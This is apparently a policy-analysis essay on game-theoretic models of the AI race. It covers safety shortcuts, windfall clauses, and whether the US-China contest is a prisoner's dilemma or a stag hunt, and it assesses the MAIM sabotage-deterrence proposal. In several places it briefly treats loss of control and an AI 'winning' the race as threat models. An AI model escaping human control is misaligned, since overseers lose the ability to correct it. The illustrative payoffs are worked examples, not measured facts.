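| Risk of a setback, *p* | With *v* = 1.5 | What teams mostly do | What pays best for all teams | Effect of enforcing safety |
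|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 − 1/(3*v*) | Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Little, since teams comply anyway |
| Between the thresholds | 33% to 78% | Unsafe | Safe | Teams are better off |
| Below 1 − 1/*v* | Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Teams lose useful innovation |

The middle zone contains two games. With *v* = 1.5, it is a prisoner's dilemma up to a risk of 67 percent and a stag hunt above that. In the stag hunt, regulators might only need to provide assurance. The version in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, designed for a laboratory test, also has a stag-hunt range, between risks of about 51 and 92 percent.

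The bottom row of the table is harder to accept, since speed comes out ahead even when the chance of a setback is nearly one in three. This is largely because the model counts a prize that arrives 1.5 times sooner as worth 1.5 times as much. If the prize were worth the same whenever it came, two safe teams would do better than two unsafe ones at any risk above zero, and this zone would disappear. The model also measures welfare only as the average payoff of the racing teams. Han and colleagues report that their main results for short races hold when a setback harms the other racers too, but the calculation still leaves out people outside the race. That omission may be tolerable when the setback is a failed product launch, but not when it is a catastrophe.

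If the finish is far away, ordinary revenue matters more than the prize, and teams can be more careful than is best for them. With the example values in *To regulate or not*, two safe teams earn 1 each per step. Suppose an unsafe team has a 50 percent chance at each step that the market finds out and rejects its product. Two unsafe teams then earn 1.5(1 − *p*) each, which is more than two safe teams earn if *p* is below a third. Teams still end up choosing safety, because a safe team gets the whole market whenever its unsafe rival is caught. Han and colleagues suggest less monitoring in such cases, though harm to outsiders could again change the answer.

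Adding more teams widens the middle zone in both short and long races. In a short race, a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, which then wins. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a similar result from a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which a more fragmented industry shifts its resources towards speed.

Teams could try to police each other by copying a rival's last move, which often sustains cooperation in repeated games, but this fails in a short race because the unsafe team gets ahead before anyone responds. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) therefore let safe teams slow down an unsafe rival, for instance by refusing to collaborate with it, though this also slows the safe teams. If the punishment is severe enough to stop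 both teams, and the prize is large, safety prevails throughout the middle zone. Neither team finishes when a punisher races an unsafe team, but punishers do well against each other, so other teams imitate them. Punishment can also suppress risk-taking that would have benefited the teams, a problem avoided by rewards that speed up safe teams.

Both evolutionary models assume that any team is equally likely to meet any other. In a real industry, many smaller firms watch a few prominent developers, whose conduct could spread much faster than anyone else's. The models' thresholds might therefore not apply.

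### Sharing the prize and trading restraint

Since lower enmity reduces risk so reliably, Bova and colleagues looked at a contract that could lower it. Under their windfall clause, the winner donates a share τ of its profits to good causes. Let *d* measure how bad a firm finds such a donation, on the same scale as enmity. A firm that has signed then behaves as if its enmity were

$$e \times \frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau d}.$$

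Suppose enmity is 0.5, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and all capabilities are public. Without a clause, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If the firms pledge half their winnings and *d* is 0.2, their effective enmity falls to 0.28 and the leader's safety level rises to 0.72. The prize is worth a tenth less to the leader, but the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.65.

Firms gain most from such a clause when the race is most dangerous, because there is more risk to reduce. With two firms, enmity of 0.5 and µ = 2, firms that don't yet know who is ahead would pledge all their winnings if they considered donating them at most about 40 percent as bad as a disaster. Many would still want to keep the pledge after learning their position.

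This result is attractive, but it requires a prize that the winner can divide and give away, which describes profits much better than military superiority. The clause also takes effect only if every competitor signs. Someone must then enforce it against a winner that may have become powerful enough to obstruct the courts, a danger that Bova and colleagues acknowledge.

In a race that unfolds over time, rivals can partly enforce restraint on each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any moment, up to a top speed of 1, while safety research advances at a constant rate *g*. Disaster can occur only when the leading firm is ahead of that research. Each firm's progress raises its own profit at rate *a* and lowers its rival's at rate *b*. Firms can sustain restraint if the hazard from racing is at least (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*), while an all-out race is an equilibrium only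 if the hazard is at most (1 − *g*)*a*. With *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, these limits are 0.5 and 1. Between the two limits, either outcome is possible, as in a stag hunt.

A more dangerous technology can therefore make restraint easier. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that can hide its progress builds a larger lead before its rival reacts. When the technology is moderately dangerous, restraint may last only if the rival reacts quickly.

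*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), also a preliminary draft, examines a bargain modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, in which states give up weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear power. Two states accumulate AI discoveries, and any new discovery may be the transformative one that ends the race. Research also causes accidents that hurt both states. Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research, and the leader shares one older discovery for each new one it makes, which keeps the gap between them constant. If either state breaks the deal, cooperation ends permanently (a "grim trigger").

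Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to honour the deal. If the leader instead paid the laggard to stay out, it would have no reason to keep paying once it was far enough ahead, and the laggard would foresee this and refuse.

When the stakes are high and ordinary AI discoveries are moderately valuable, such a deal works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large. In one example, the deal holds when the leader is two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the laggard prefers to race, and with a gap of three or more, the leader sees too little threat to share anything. Higher stakes can make a deal easier, because the leader has more to lose if the laggard overtakes it. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, no deal is necessary, because a laggard that is far enough behind gives up.

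The leader still builds the transformative system under this bargain. The two states avoid duplicate research and some accidents, but the laggard has to accept coming second. It might well refuse if it expected the leader to use the system to dominate it.

Set against all these variants, the lessons of 2013 fare as follows:

| Lesson of the 2013 model | How well it holds | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
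| Lower enmity reduces risk | Robust when teams choose their precautions | If deals are possible, higher stakes can sometimes help |
| Risk falls when shortcuts gain little | Mostly robust | µ and decisiveness *m* |
| Fewer teams are safer | Usually holds | µ, if teams know only their own strength; whether customers pay for safety |
| Learning your own strength adds risk | Robust in one-off races | Little, though the risk can be zero either way |
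| Learning rivals' strength adds risk | Fragile | *m*, µ and enmity; over time, how long firms can hide progress |
| A longer lead makes the race safer | Reverses if a hostile laggard can still win | Enmity multiplied by *h*, the power of the laggard's technology |
| Cheaper precautions reduce risk | Can reverse | How dangerous the most powerful version is, and enmity |

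## Is the contest between the United States and China a prisoner's dilemma?

Policy debates usually treat the teams in these models as the United States and China, and the argument is mostly about which two-by-two game the two countries are playing. The answer affects what diplomacy could achieve, because reassurance can be enough to secure restraint in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

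Commentators sometimes call the contest a prisoner's dilemma without working out the payoffs. An article on China-US Focus, a website about relations between the two countries, describes a "Prisoner's Dilemma" in which decisions that serve one country's interests can harm everyone's. That can also happen in chicken and in a stag hunt, so the description doesn't show which game the two countries are playing.

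### RAND's two games

The 2025 model by Abraham and colleagues can produce either game. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one country builds AGI and gets *A*, while the other, which can still adopt the technology later, gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of building it. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, which is between zero and one half. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands for dangers such as an uncontrolled AGI, new weapons of mass destruction or a war between great powers.

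Suppose the rival keeps to the baseline pace. A country that accelerates raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, which is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), but it brings on the cost *c*. Accelerating pays if

$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c.$$

If the rival accelerates, the country loses *c* whatever it does. Accelerating now raises its chance from *x* back to 0.5, which is worth the same amount, and adds no further loss. Each country therefore accelerates whenever its rival does. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the inequality holds, and a coordination game with the payoff order of a stag hunt if *c* is larger.

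With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.3, the dividing line is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6:

| Shared cost *c* | Both baseline | Accelerate alone | Both accelerate | Baseline alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6.6 | 5 | 3.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 6 | 4.6 | 3 | 1.4 | Stag hunt |

The title of the RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, describes only the first row, but the second row doesn't require extreme assumptions. The cost *c* combines how likely a disaster is with how bad it would be. If accelerating adds a 10 percent chance of disaster, the loss from it must be 16 for *c* to reach the line, twice the difference between coming first and coming second. The line also depends on the size of the winner's advantage, and would drop to 0.4 if the second country got 8 instead of 2. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), whose work Roussel and colleagues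 cite, questioned whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage at all.

Even in a stag hunt, restraint makes sense for each country only if it is confident enough that the other will also show restraint. In this model, the formula for the required confidence reduces to (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)/*c*. In the example, each country must be 80 percent sure of the other's restraint if *c* is 2, and 53 percent sure if *c* is 3. If *c* is just above the threshold for a stag hunt, each must be nearly certain.

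In the repeated version, let *a* be the chance that AGI arrives in a given round, and *r* how much more a country earns from ordinary AI per round when both hold back than when it accelerates alone. If each country keeps to one pace until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is stable when

$$\frac{a}{1-a}\,\bigl[(0.5 - x)(A - B) - c\bigr] < r.$$

With *c* = 1 and *r* = 0.1, this holds if the chance of AGI arriving is below about 14 percent per round. But *r* could easily be negative, because a country that accelerates alone may well earn more in the meantime. In a prisoner's dilemma, restraint would then depend on the threat of later punishment.

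### The case for a stag hunt

The idea that restraint might be selfishly rational is older than RAND's model. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complained that people picture coordination as cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, where every rational party has an incentive to defect. Grace's counterexample was that the whole world coordinates on eating hardly any sand, because almost nobody wants to eat it. By the same reasoning, people need only recognise the danger to refrain from building an AI that would probably destroy its own maker.

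Grace listed several technologies that people do want but that have advanced much more slowly than they could have, including human cloning and the genetic modification of people. Countries have mostly not pursued these, even without an explicit agreement and even though they might have made a country more competitive. These cases count against the idea that valuable technology is unstoppable. They are weaker evidence about AGI, since few governments expected that forgoing these technologies would lose them a war. Grace's nuclear example, the success of non-proliferation, is more comparable to AGI, but it relied on treaties and inspections.

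In a later essay for TIME, Grace gave a reason why an AI race might differ from an ordinary arms race. A country that gets far enough ahead in an ordinary arms race wins, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, in which case rushing is the losing move. The fact that everyone is rushing does not prove that rushing is wise. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) imagines several cities, each racing to haul a wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies can do the same, though whether any city should want a horse depends on what is inside.

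Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) added the dangers of the race between states. According to Roussel and colleagues, the paper argued that a race maximises threats such as great-power war and loss of control, so mutual restraint is the only sound course for rational states. It called the situation a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. War is a danger because, as AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* explains, if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, China's planners would have to choose between permanent subordination and military action to prevent it.

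In the RAND formula, *A* − *B* and *c* are independent, but if a bigger prize makes war more likely, *c* rises along with *A* − *B*. If it rises in proportion and *x* = 0.3, the game is a stag hunt whenever *c* is more than a fifth of *A* − *B*, however large the prize becomes. Advocates of racing could then no longer strengthen the case for a prisoner's dilemma by stressing how much is at stake. Abraham and colleagues list a link between costs and rewards as a possible extension of their model, though nobody knows how strong the link is.

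Young's *Who's Driving?* (2025) also treated the race as a trust dilemma. According to Abraham and colleagues, Young and several other researchers recommended measures such as an international consortium with real-time access to the most advanced models and penalties for countries that defect. Penalties lower the payoff from racing alone, so they would help even if the race is a prisoner's dilemma instead.

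### How likely does disaster have to be?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, gave a numerical boundary between the two games. It responded to two writers who thought restraint was hopeless. Leopold Aschenbrenner had argued in 2024 that any arms control agreement would be extremely unstable in a tight race, because either side could break out of it and reach superintelligence first. Hunter Ash had argued in 2026 that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%", since a country without its own AGI could not retaliate against one that had it.

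Let *W* be the value of winning with a safe system. Losing to a rival's safe system is worth −*W*, a disaster is worth −*D*, and if nobody builds, both sides get 0. Let *p* be the chance that the winner loses control of its system. A country that builds alone expects (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, so if its rival holds back, it should also hold back when

$$pD > (1-p)W, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \frac{W}{W + D}.$$

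If its rival is building, a country that also builds is equally likely to win or lose. The gain and loss cancel out, leaving an expected payoff of −*pD*. A country that holds back expects −(1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, which is worse. Above the threshold, each side therefore wants to match the other, as in a stag hunt.

| How bad doom is, compared with how good winning is | Chance of doom above which restraint can be stable |
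|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% |
| 9 times as bad | 10% |
| 99 times as bad | 1% |

Ash's figure fits only the first row, where the harm of human extinction is no greater than the benefit of victory. The post calls the second row's assumption fairly conservative and notes that the heads of Anthropic and xAI have given probabilities of 10 percent or more.

The algebra is right, but "can be stable" is a weak claim. At exactly 10 percent in the second row, restraint makes sense only for a country that is certain its rival will do the same. At 20 percent, each country needs to be 44 percent sure. The post points out that the threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing is, so fear of defeat can never turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. That is true, but fear of defeat does raise the confidence that each side needs. If losing is five times as bad as winning is good, the required confidence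 at 20 percent rises from 44 to 71 percent. Jervis made the same point about the hunter who will starve without food today.

The ratio of *D* to *W* is also less settled than the table suggests. One reader replied that a leader might think fast progress would let them live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. For someone who values winning twice as much as they fear doom, the threshold is 67 percent. The author answered that government leaders probably don't consider life extension in these decisions, though the heads of AI companies might.

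### Four outcomes and a 15 percent risk

The United States and China may differ in strength, although the models discussed so far treat them as equals. Roussel and colleagues allow for a leader and a laggard. Each state either races or pauses to make its system completely safe. If a state that raced wins, its system has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe −*C*. In the winner-takes-all version, a rival's safe win is worth 0. Racing makes a state more likely to come first, but the outcome also depends on luck. With the paper's lower setting for uncertainty, a state that pauses while an equally strong rival races still wins 18 percent of the time.

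Four outcomes are possible. The formulas in the paper's appendix give these ranges for *C*:

| Outcome | What the states do | Equal states | Leader ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | Leader pauses, laggard races | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

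A lead of 0.2 gives the leader an 88 percent chance of winning if both states make the same choice. Such a leader has little reason to take risks, while the laggard has the most to gain from them. If the United States is ahead, "Subversion" is the worrying case, because American caution would then not persuade China to slow down.

An article in Lawfare argued that a truce makes more sense the closer the contest is. The table partly supports this. Mutual restraint can be stable between equals once *C* passes 1.6, compared with 3.6 when one side has the lead of 0.2. But equals need to trust each other until *C* reaches 8.9, whereas with the lead of 0.2, the leader pauses regardless and the laggard can simply follow.

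The 15 percent figure has weak support. Roussel and colleagues derive it from surveys of AI researchers. Median forecasts of human extinction were often around 5 percent, and between 38 and 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on that scale. In an older survey, the estimated risk of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31 percent. None of these is an estimate of 15 percent, and the share of researchers who see at least a 10 percent chance of disaster is not a probability of disaster. More seriously, the surveys covered the overall danger from AI, whereas the model requires an estimate of the extra danger that a state creates by racing instead of pausing. The model also assumes that pausing brings the danger to zero.

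Changing the 15 percent risk figure can move the boundaries a long way. With a 5 percent risk, equal states enter the "Trust" range at 2.9 and "Safe Harmony" at 5.2. These boundaries are fairly close to the originals because, in the model, a state that takes less risk also gains less speed. If racing carried a 5 percent risk but gave the same speed as before, the boundaries would be 6.8 and 32. Any claim about which of the four outcomes the United States and China are in therefore depends on the 15 percent figure, although the outcomes themselves do not.

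The moratorium in this model is a temporary halt that always ends with one of the two states winning safely. A real one might last for decades and produce no superintelligence, which would be less attractive to a state that badly wanted the technology. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language account of the model, claims only that a moratorium can be in a state's self-interest and leaves open whether the conditions for this hold today.

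### When the size of the disaster drops out

In all three models, a bad enough disaster makes restraint possible. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper that first appeared in December 2025, reached the opposite conclusion. Two countries must decide whether to deploy an AGI worth *V*. Deployment costs *I*, and the system is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, both countries lose *D*. When the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

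$$\text{Leader: } \pi V - (1-\pi)D - I, \qquad \text{Follower: } -(1-\pi)D.$$

The expected loss from disaster is the same for leading and following, so it cancels out when the two are compared. Leading is therefore better whenever *V* > *I*/π, however terrible the disaster. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that refrains from attacking survives.

If π = 0.8, *I* = 1, *V* = 3 and *D* = 20, the leader expects −2.6 and the follower −4, so a country that expects its rival to deploy would deploy first, even though it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls the range of *V* where this happens the "suicide region", which here runs from 1.25 to 6.25. Doubling *D* to 40 lowers the expected payoffs to −6.6 for the leader and −8 for the follower. The gap is still 1.4, and the region now extends up to *V* = 11.25.

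This calculation leaves out the possibility that neither country deploys. Suppose both can wait, for a payoff of 0, and each has an even chance of being the leader if both try to deploy at once. With *D* = 20, the payoffs are 0 for waiting together, −2.6 for deploying alone, −3.3 for deploying together and −4 for waiting alone, which makes the game a stag hunt. The payoffs have this order at any point in the suicide region, because the region consists of the cases in which leading is worse than neither country deploying but better than following.

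A larger disaster also makes restraint easier here. If *D* is 20, each country needs to be 21 percent sure that the other will wait, but if *D* is 40, it needs to be only 10 percent sure. *D* stops affecting the decision only when a country is certain that its rival will deploy, which is what Tan assumes. Tan says that Abraham and colleagues model the choice before a race begins, whereas Tan's model starts with the race under way and assumes the rival will accelerate. The two results are compatible, and the dispute is mostly about what each country can expect of the other.

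Tan's preferred remedies change the payoffs. One is to make developers post collateral that they forfeit if they deploy without independent safety certification. Fully correcting the incentives would require collateral of twice *D*, which Tan admits no company or state could afford when *D* is the cost of global ruin. Another is to give the follower a share of the prize. In the example with *D* = 20, that share would have to be 44 percent for the countries to wait as long as is best for them jointly.

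### Does a second racer add risk?

In Tan's model, RAND's and the one in the LessWrong post, once one country is racing, the danger is the same whether or not the other joins in. Their conclusions depend largely on this assumption, which implies that holding back protects nobody and that every country should join a race it can't stop.

The RAND example shows what happens without this assumption. Keep *c* as the cost if one country accelerates, and let *k* be the additional cost if the second does too. Joining a race still brings a gain of 1.6, but it now also costs *k*:

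| | Second racer adds less than 1.6 | Second racer adds more than 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| **First racer costs less than 1.6** | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
| **First racer costs more than 1.6** | Stag hunt | Harmony |

The debate over whether the contest is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt concerns only the left-hand column. In the right-hand column, which includes chicken, a country holds back out of self-interest when its rival races. Abraham and colleagues dismiss chicken as unrealistic for AGI because, in their model, it would require the slower country to be more likely to win. But chicken can also arise if a second racer adds enough danger, and they acknowledge that such an effect would change the game.

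The boundaries in the LessWrong post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* are just as sensitive. In the comments, its author agreed that if the losing side's AI could also cause doom, restraint could be the only stable outcome over a wide range of probabilities. If each system independently has a probability *p* of causing a disaster, building when the rival also builds adds *p*(1 − *p*)*D* in expected losses and (1 − *p*)*W* in expected gains. Holding back is therefore better when *p* exceeds *W*/*D*, or about 11 percent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. The game would be a prisoner's dilemma below 10 percent and a stag hunt only between 10 and 11 percent. Above that, each country would do better to hold back whatever the other did, so neither would need to trust the other.

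The model of Roussel and colleagues also arrives at the right-hand column, but for a different reason. A state that pauses might still win, and its system would be safe. If the two states are equally matched, a pause by one lowers the overall risk from 15 to about 12 percent, even if the other keeps racing. With a high enough *C*, that three-point reduction outweighs the pausing state's lower chance of winning.

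Which column is realistic depends on how a disaster would happen. If the first superintelligence determines the outcome, a second developer adds danger mainly by making the first one hurry, as the runner-up does in *Racing to the Precipice*. If several uncontrolled systems could each do catastrophic harm, or if a closer race makes war more likely, the second developer adds much more danger. If one reckless project already makes catastrophe nearly certain, a second adds little, and Tan's logic applies. None of these papers measures how much danger the second developer adds. That question deserves more attention than what the game is called, because the answer determines whether one country could sensibly slow down without waiting for the other.

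### Shared beliefs and verification

Martin and Kelly (2026) made the most recent case for restraint in the online journal Just Security in November 2026. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, they argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. The following day, in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they added that states can constrain frontier AI development and deployment in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits.

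The RAND model gives both countries the same estimate of *c*, but restraint can fail if just one country's estimate is low. Suppose that the United States puts *c* at 1 and China puts it at 3. Racing is then the dominant strategy for the United States, and China's best reply is to race too, even though it would prefer mutual restraint. The same happens if the estimates are swapped. For restraint to hold, both countries need high estimates, and each must also believe that the other's is high. Abraham and colleagues therefore call for common knowledge of the risks as well as ways to verify restraint. In the essay *A Theory of International AI Coordination*, the game likewise depends on the payoffs that each side perceives.

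The two governments seem to view the danger differently. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* observes that the renaming of "safety" institutions as "security" ones suggests a change from managing a common risk to seeking an advantage. Public language is an imperfect guide to a government's private estimate of the danger, but a rival has little other evidence.

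Agreement that AI is dangerous may not be enough if each country considers its own developers more careful. Tan shows that the size of the disaster then matters again, and that a larger disaster gives each country more reason to deploy first. In the earlier example with *D* = 20, suppose a country believes its own system is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's 70 percent. It expects deploying first to reduce its loss by 2, which is more than the cost of deployment, so it would rather deploy a worthless system than let its rival go first. Doubling *D* would double that incentive. A campaign to raise awareness of AI risk could therefore speed up a race between countries that distrust each other's engineers.

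In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) accepts that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too, but thinks that shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide this confidence without trust. This is a reasonable hope in a stag hunt, where inspections can reassure a country as well as goodwill can, but in a prisoner's dilemma inspections help only if a country caught cheating is penalized.

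Even good monitoring may stop helping when AGI is close. In Tan's analysis, reliable evidence that a rival is years from AGI lets the leader take its time, but evidence that the leader is about to deploy could prompt the laggard to release an unsafe system first. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject arms control altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, stressing how greatly AI could amplify a state's power. In the RAND model, that corresponds to a large *A* − *B*, which makes a prisoner's dilemma more likely unless *c* is also large.

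China may also object to the terms of a deal. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects that it would refuse any deal that kept it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual agreement. The RAND model leaves out this problem because it assumes that mutual restraint gives each country an even chance of being first. Suppose instead that a freeze left China with no chance of being first, while accelerating alone gave it a 30 percent chance. With *A* = 10 and *B* = 2, China would then refuse unless *c* exceeded 2.4, compared with 1.6 when the countries are equal, so a deal that works for two equal rivals could fail for a leader and a laggard with the same fear of disaster.

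Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) judge in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that neither country is ready to slow down but that they still have plenty to discuss. Such talks could be worthwhile before any agreement on restraint, because what each side learns about how great the other thinks the danger is may determine which game they are playing.

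## Can the threat of sabotage deter states from racing to superintelligence?

In a stag hunt, each country has to trust that the other will hold back too. A threat could replace some of that trust. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too close. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which an attack by either side would also destroy the attacker. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

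### Why a nuclear first strike doesn't pay

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that building nuclear weapons and using them are different games. Suppose an arsenal costs 1, and a country with the only arsenal can take 2 from its rival. A country that builds alone then gets 1, and its rival gets −2. If both build, the result is a standoff and each gets −1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by building, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither built.

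Once both countries have arsenals, the main question is whether the victim of a surprise attack could still hit back. These payoffs are invented to show the difference:

| | Peace | Strike first | Both strike | Suffer a first strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The victim can still hit back** | 0 | −80 | −90 | −100 |
| **A first strike disarms the victim** | 0 | −10 | −50 | −100 |

In the top row, both countries have a *secure second strike*, meaning weapons that would survive any attack, such as missiles on submarines. Striking first is then a disaster for the attacker. In the bottom row, the attacker escapes most of the damage.

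Both rows are stag hunts, and in each, both countries like peace best. But by the threshold formula for stag hunts, a country in the top row needs to be only 11 percent sure that its rival won't attack in order to hold back itself, while a country in the bottom row needs to be 83 percent sure. A country in the bottom row might therefore attack a rival that is probably peaceful, because it can't rule out that the rival is reasoning the same way. Schelling analysed this spiral in *The Strategy of Conflict*. A secure second strike keeps the peace by removing the advantage of attacking first.

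### What MAIM threatens, and when

Under MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to disable a threatening project before it produces a superintelligence, rather than wait for an attack and then retaliate. The possible measures escalate from spying and covert interference to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks on data centres.

The main trigger for sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers and each generation builds the next. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, distinguishes this from today's research, in which AI only assists. A country that started a recursion might turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, or lose control of the result.

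Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM already describes the situation of the leading AI powers. They argue that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether or not the rival keeps control of it, so the state has a motive for sabotage. It also has the means, because advanced AI depends on large, visible data centres, a fragile supply chain and companies with weak security. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in TIME, makes the more modest claim that MAIM "will become the default regime" as nations recognise the possibility.

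MAIM is also a policy proposal. Its proponents want states to tell each other which AI projects they would consider intolerable, agree on ways to verify what is happening in data centres, and build those centres far from cities. They also want states not to protect AI projects so heavily that rivals could no longer disrupt them.

*Superintelligence Strategy* compares MAD with MAIM and includes a tree of possible outcomes, but it argues for deterrence without assigning payoffs or deriving an equilibrium. Hendrycks and Khoja later called the comparison a "pedagogical parallel" and said that the case for MAIM rests on features specific to AI. The paper therefore offers an analogy and an informal strategic argument, and it gives no conditions under which the threat of sabotage would fail.

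### How certain must failure be?

A small illustrative calculation, which is not in the paper, supplies some conditions. Let *G* be what a state gains if its bid for dominance succeeds, and *L* what it loses if rivals stop the bid, both compared with not trying. Let *q* be the chance that rivals detect the bid and stop it. The threat deters the bid when

$$qL > (1-q)G, \quad \text{that is, when } q > \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

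With *G* = 10 and *L* = 5, *q* must exceed two thirds. The required chance depends heavily on how much failure costs:

| Loss from a failed bid, *L* (with *G* = 10) | Chance of detection and sabotage needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing short of certainty |
| 5 | 67% |
| 40 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 1% |

The last row resembles nuclear deterrence, where retaliation would be so destructive that even a small chance of it is enough to deter. A state whose AI project fails loses money, hardware and time, which puts MAIM much higher in the table. Hendrycks and Khoja find it unhelpful to judge MAIM by the assumptions behind MAD, because MAD worked even when those assumptions were strained. But a threat to a project, unlike a threat of national destruction, can't deter if there is a lot of doubt about whether it would work.

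The rival must also be willing to carry out the threat. If a successful bid would cause the rival a loss of *D*, and sabotage would bring it an expected loss of *w* from retaliation and escalation, the rival gains from sabotage when *qD* > *w*. With *q* = 0.8 and *D* = 20, this holds as long as *w* is below 16. The other state foresees this and expects a payoff of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2 from a bid, so it doesn't make one and the rival doesn't need to carry out the sabotage.

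That outcome is an equilibrium. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists reasons why it might never form. These reasons concern the size of the numbers and what each side knows about them, and don't show that the equilibrium is impossible. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* similarly argues that deterrence needs a clear red line, a credible threat and a real penalty, and that MAIM as first proposed falls short on them.

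### How large is the prize?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that superintelligence would bring world domination, which is an objection to *G*. When they wrote, China was only about six months behind the United States. It could probably steal the leading models, and its nuclear weapons might remain a deterrent even against a country with much better AI.

A smaller prize makes a bid easier to deter. If *G* is 4 instead of 10, a 44 percent chance of being stopped is enough. But a rival that expects to keep up also has less to fear, so *D* falls too, and the rival has less reason to risk a conflict by sabotaging the bid. If the gap between the countries stays small, MAIM is less likely to operate, but it is also less necessary.

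Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the leading AI companies are planning for a recursion, which could open a gap quickly. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects a thousand incremental steps instead of a leap, with progress much faster in some fields than in others. Even a brilliant discovery may need years of testing and manufacturing before it changes the balance of power. This disagreement is mostly about technology, but deterrence depends on what governments believe about it, so a government that wrongly expects a sudden leap could still order an attack.

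### Can rivals see a bid coming?

Jason Ross Arnold challenged assumptions about *q* in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies and satellites can track chips and data centres, but better algorithms are much harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with R1, a model that needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors. Arnold added that a breakthrough might come faster than intelligence agencies can interpret it, and that they would have to watch many laboratories at once. Spying that reveals a rival's progress can also reveal how to copy it, so the rival has good reason not to tolerate the spying.

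If rivals miss a bid, *q* falls. Arnold also worries about false alarms, such as mistaking a stockpile of chips for a nationwide cloud service for a race to superintelligence. These weaken deterrence in a less obvious way. Suppose a state that holds back still faces a chance *f* of sabotage. The threat then works only if

$$q > \frac{G + fL}{G+L}.$$

In the example, a 40 percent chance of a mistaken attack raises the required *q* from 67 to 80 percent. If rivals can't tell a bid from ordinary development at all, *f* equals *q*, and no threat short of certainty deters a state from making a bid, because holding back doesn't make an attack less likely.

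In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to reach superintelligence, which leaves time to act. If it were faster, they say, states could use verification to enforce an earlier red line. They also argue that poor visibility would be a problem in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. This is true, but the threat of sabotage gives states another reason to hide their work. In AI Frontiers, Arnold predicts disinformation campaigns to make a country's AI look less advanced than it is.

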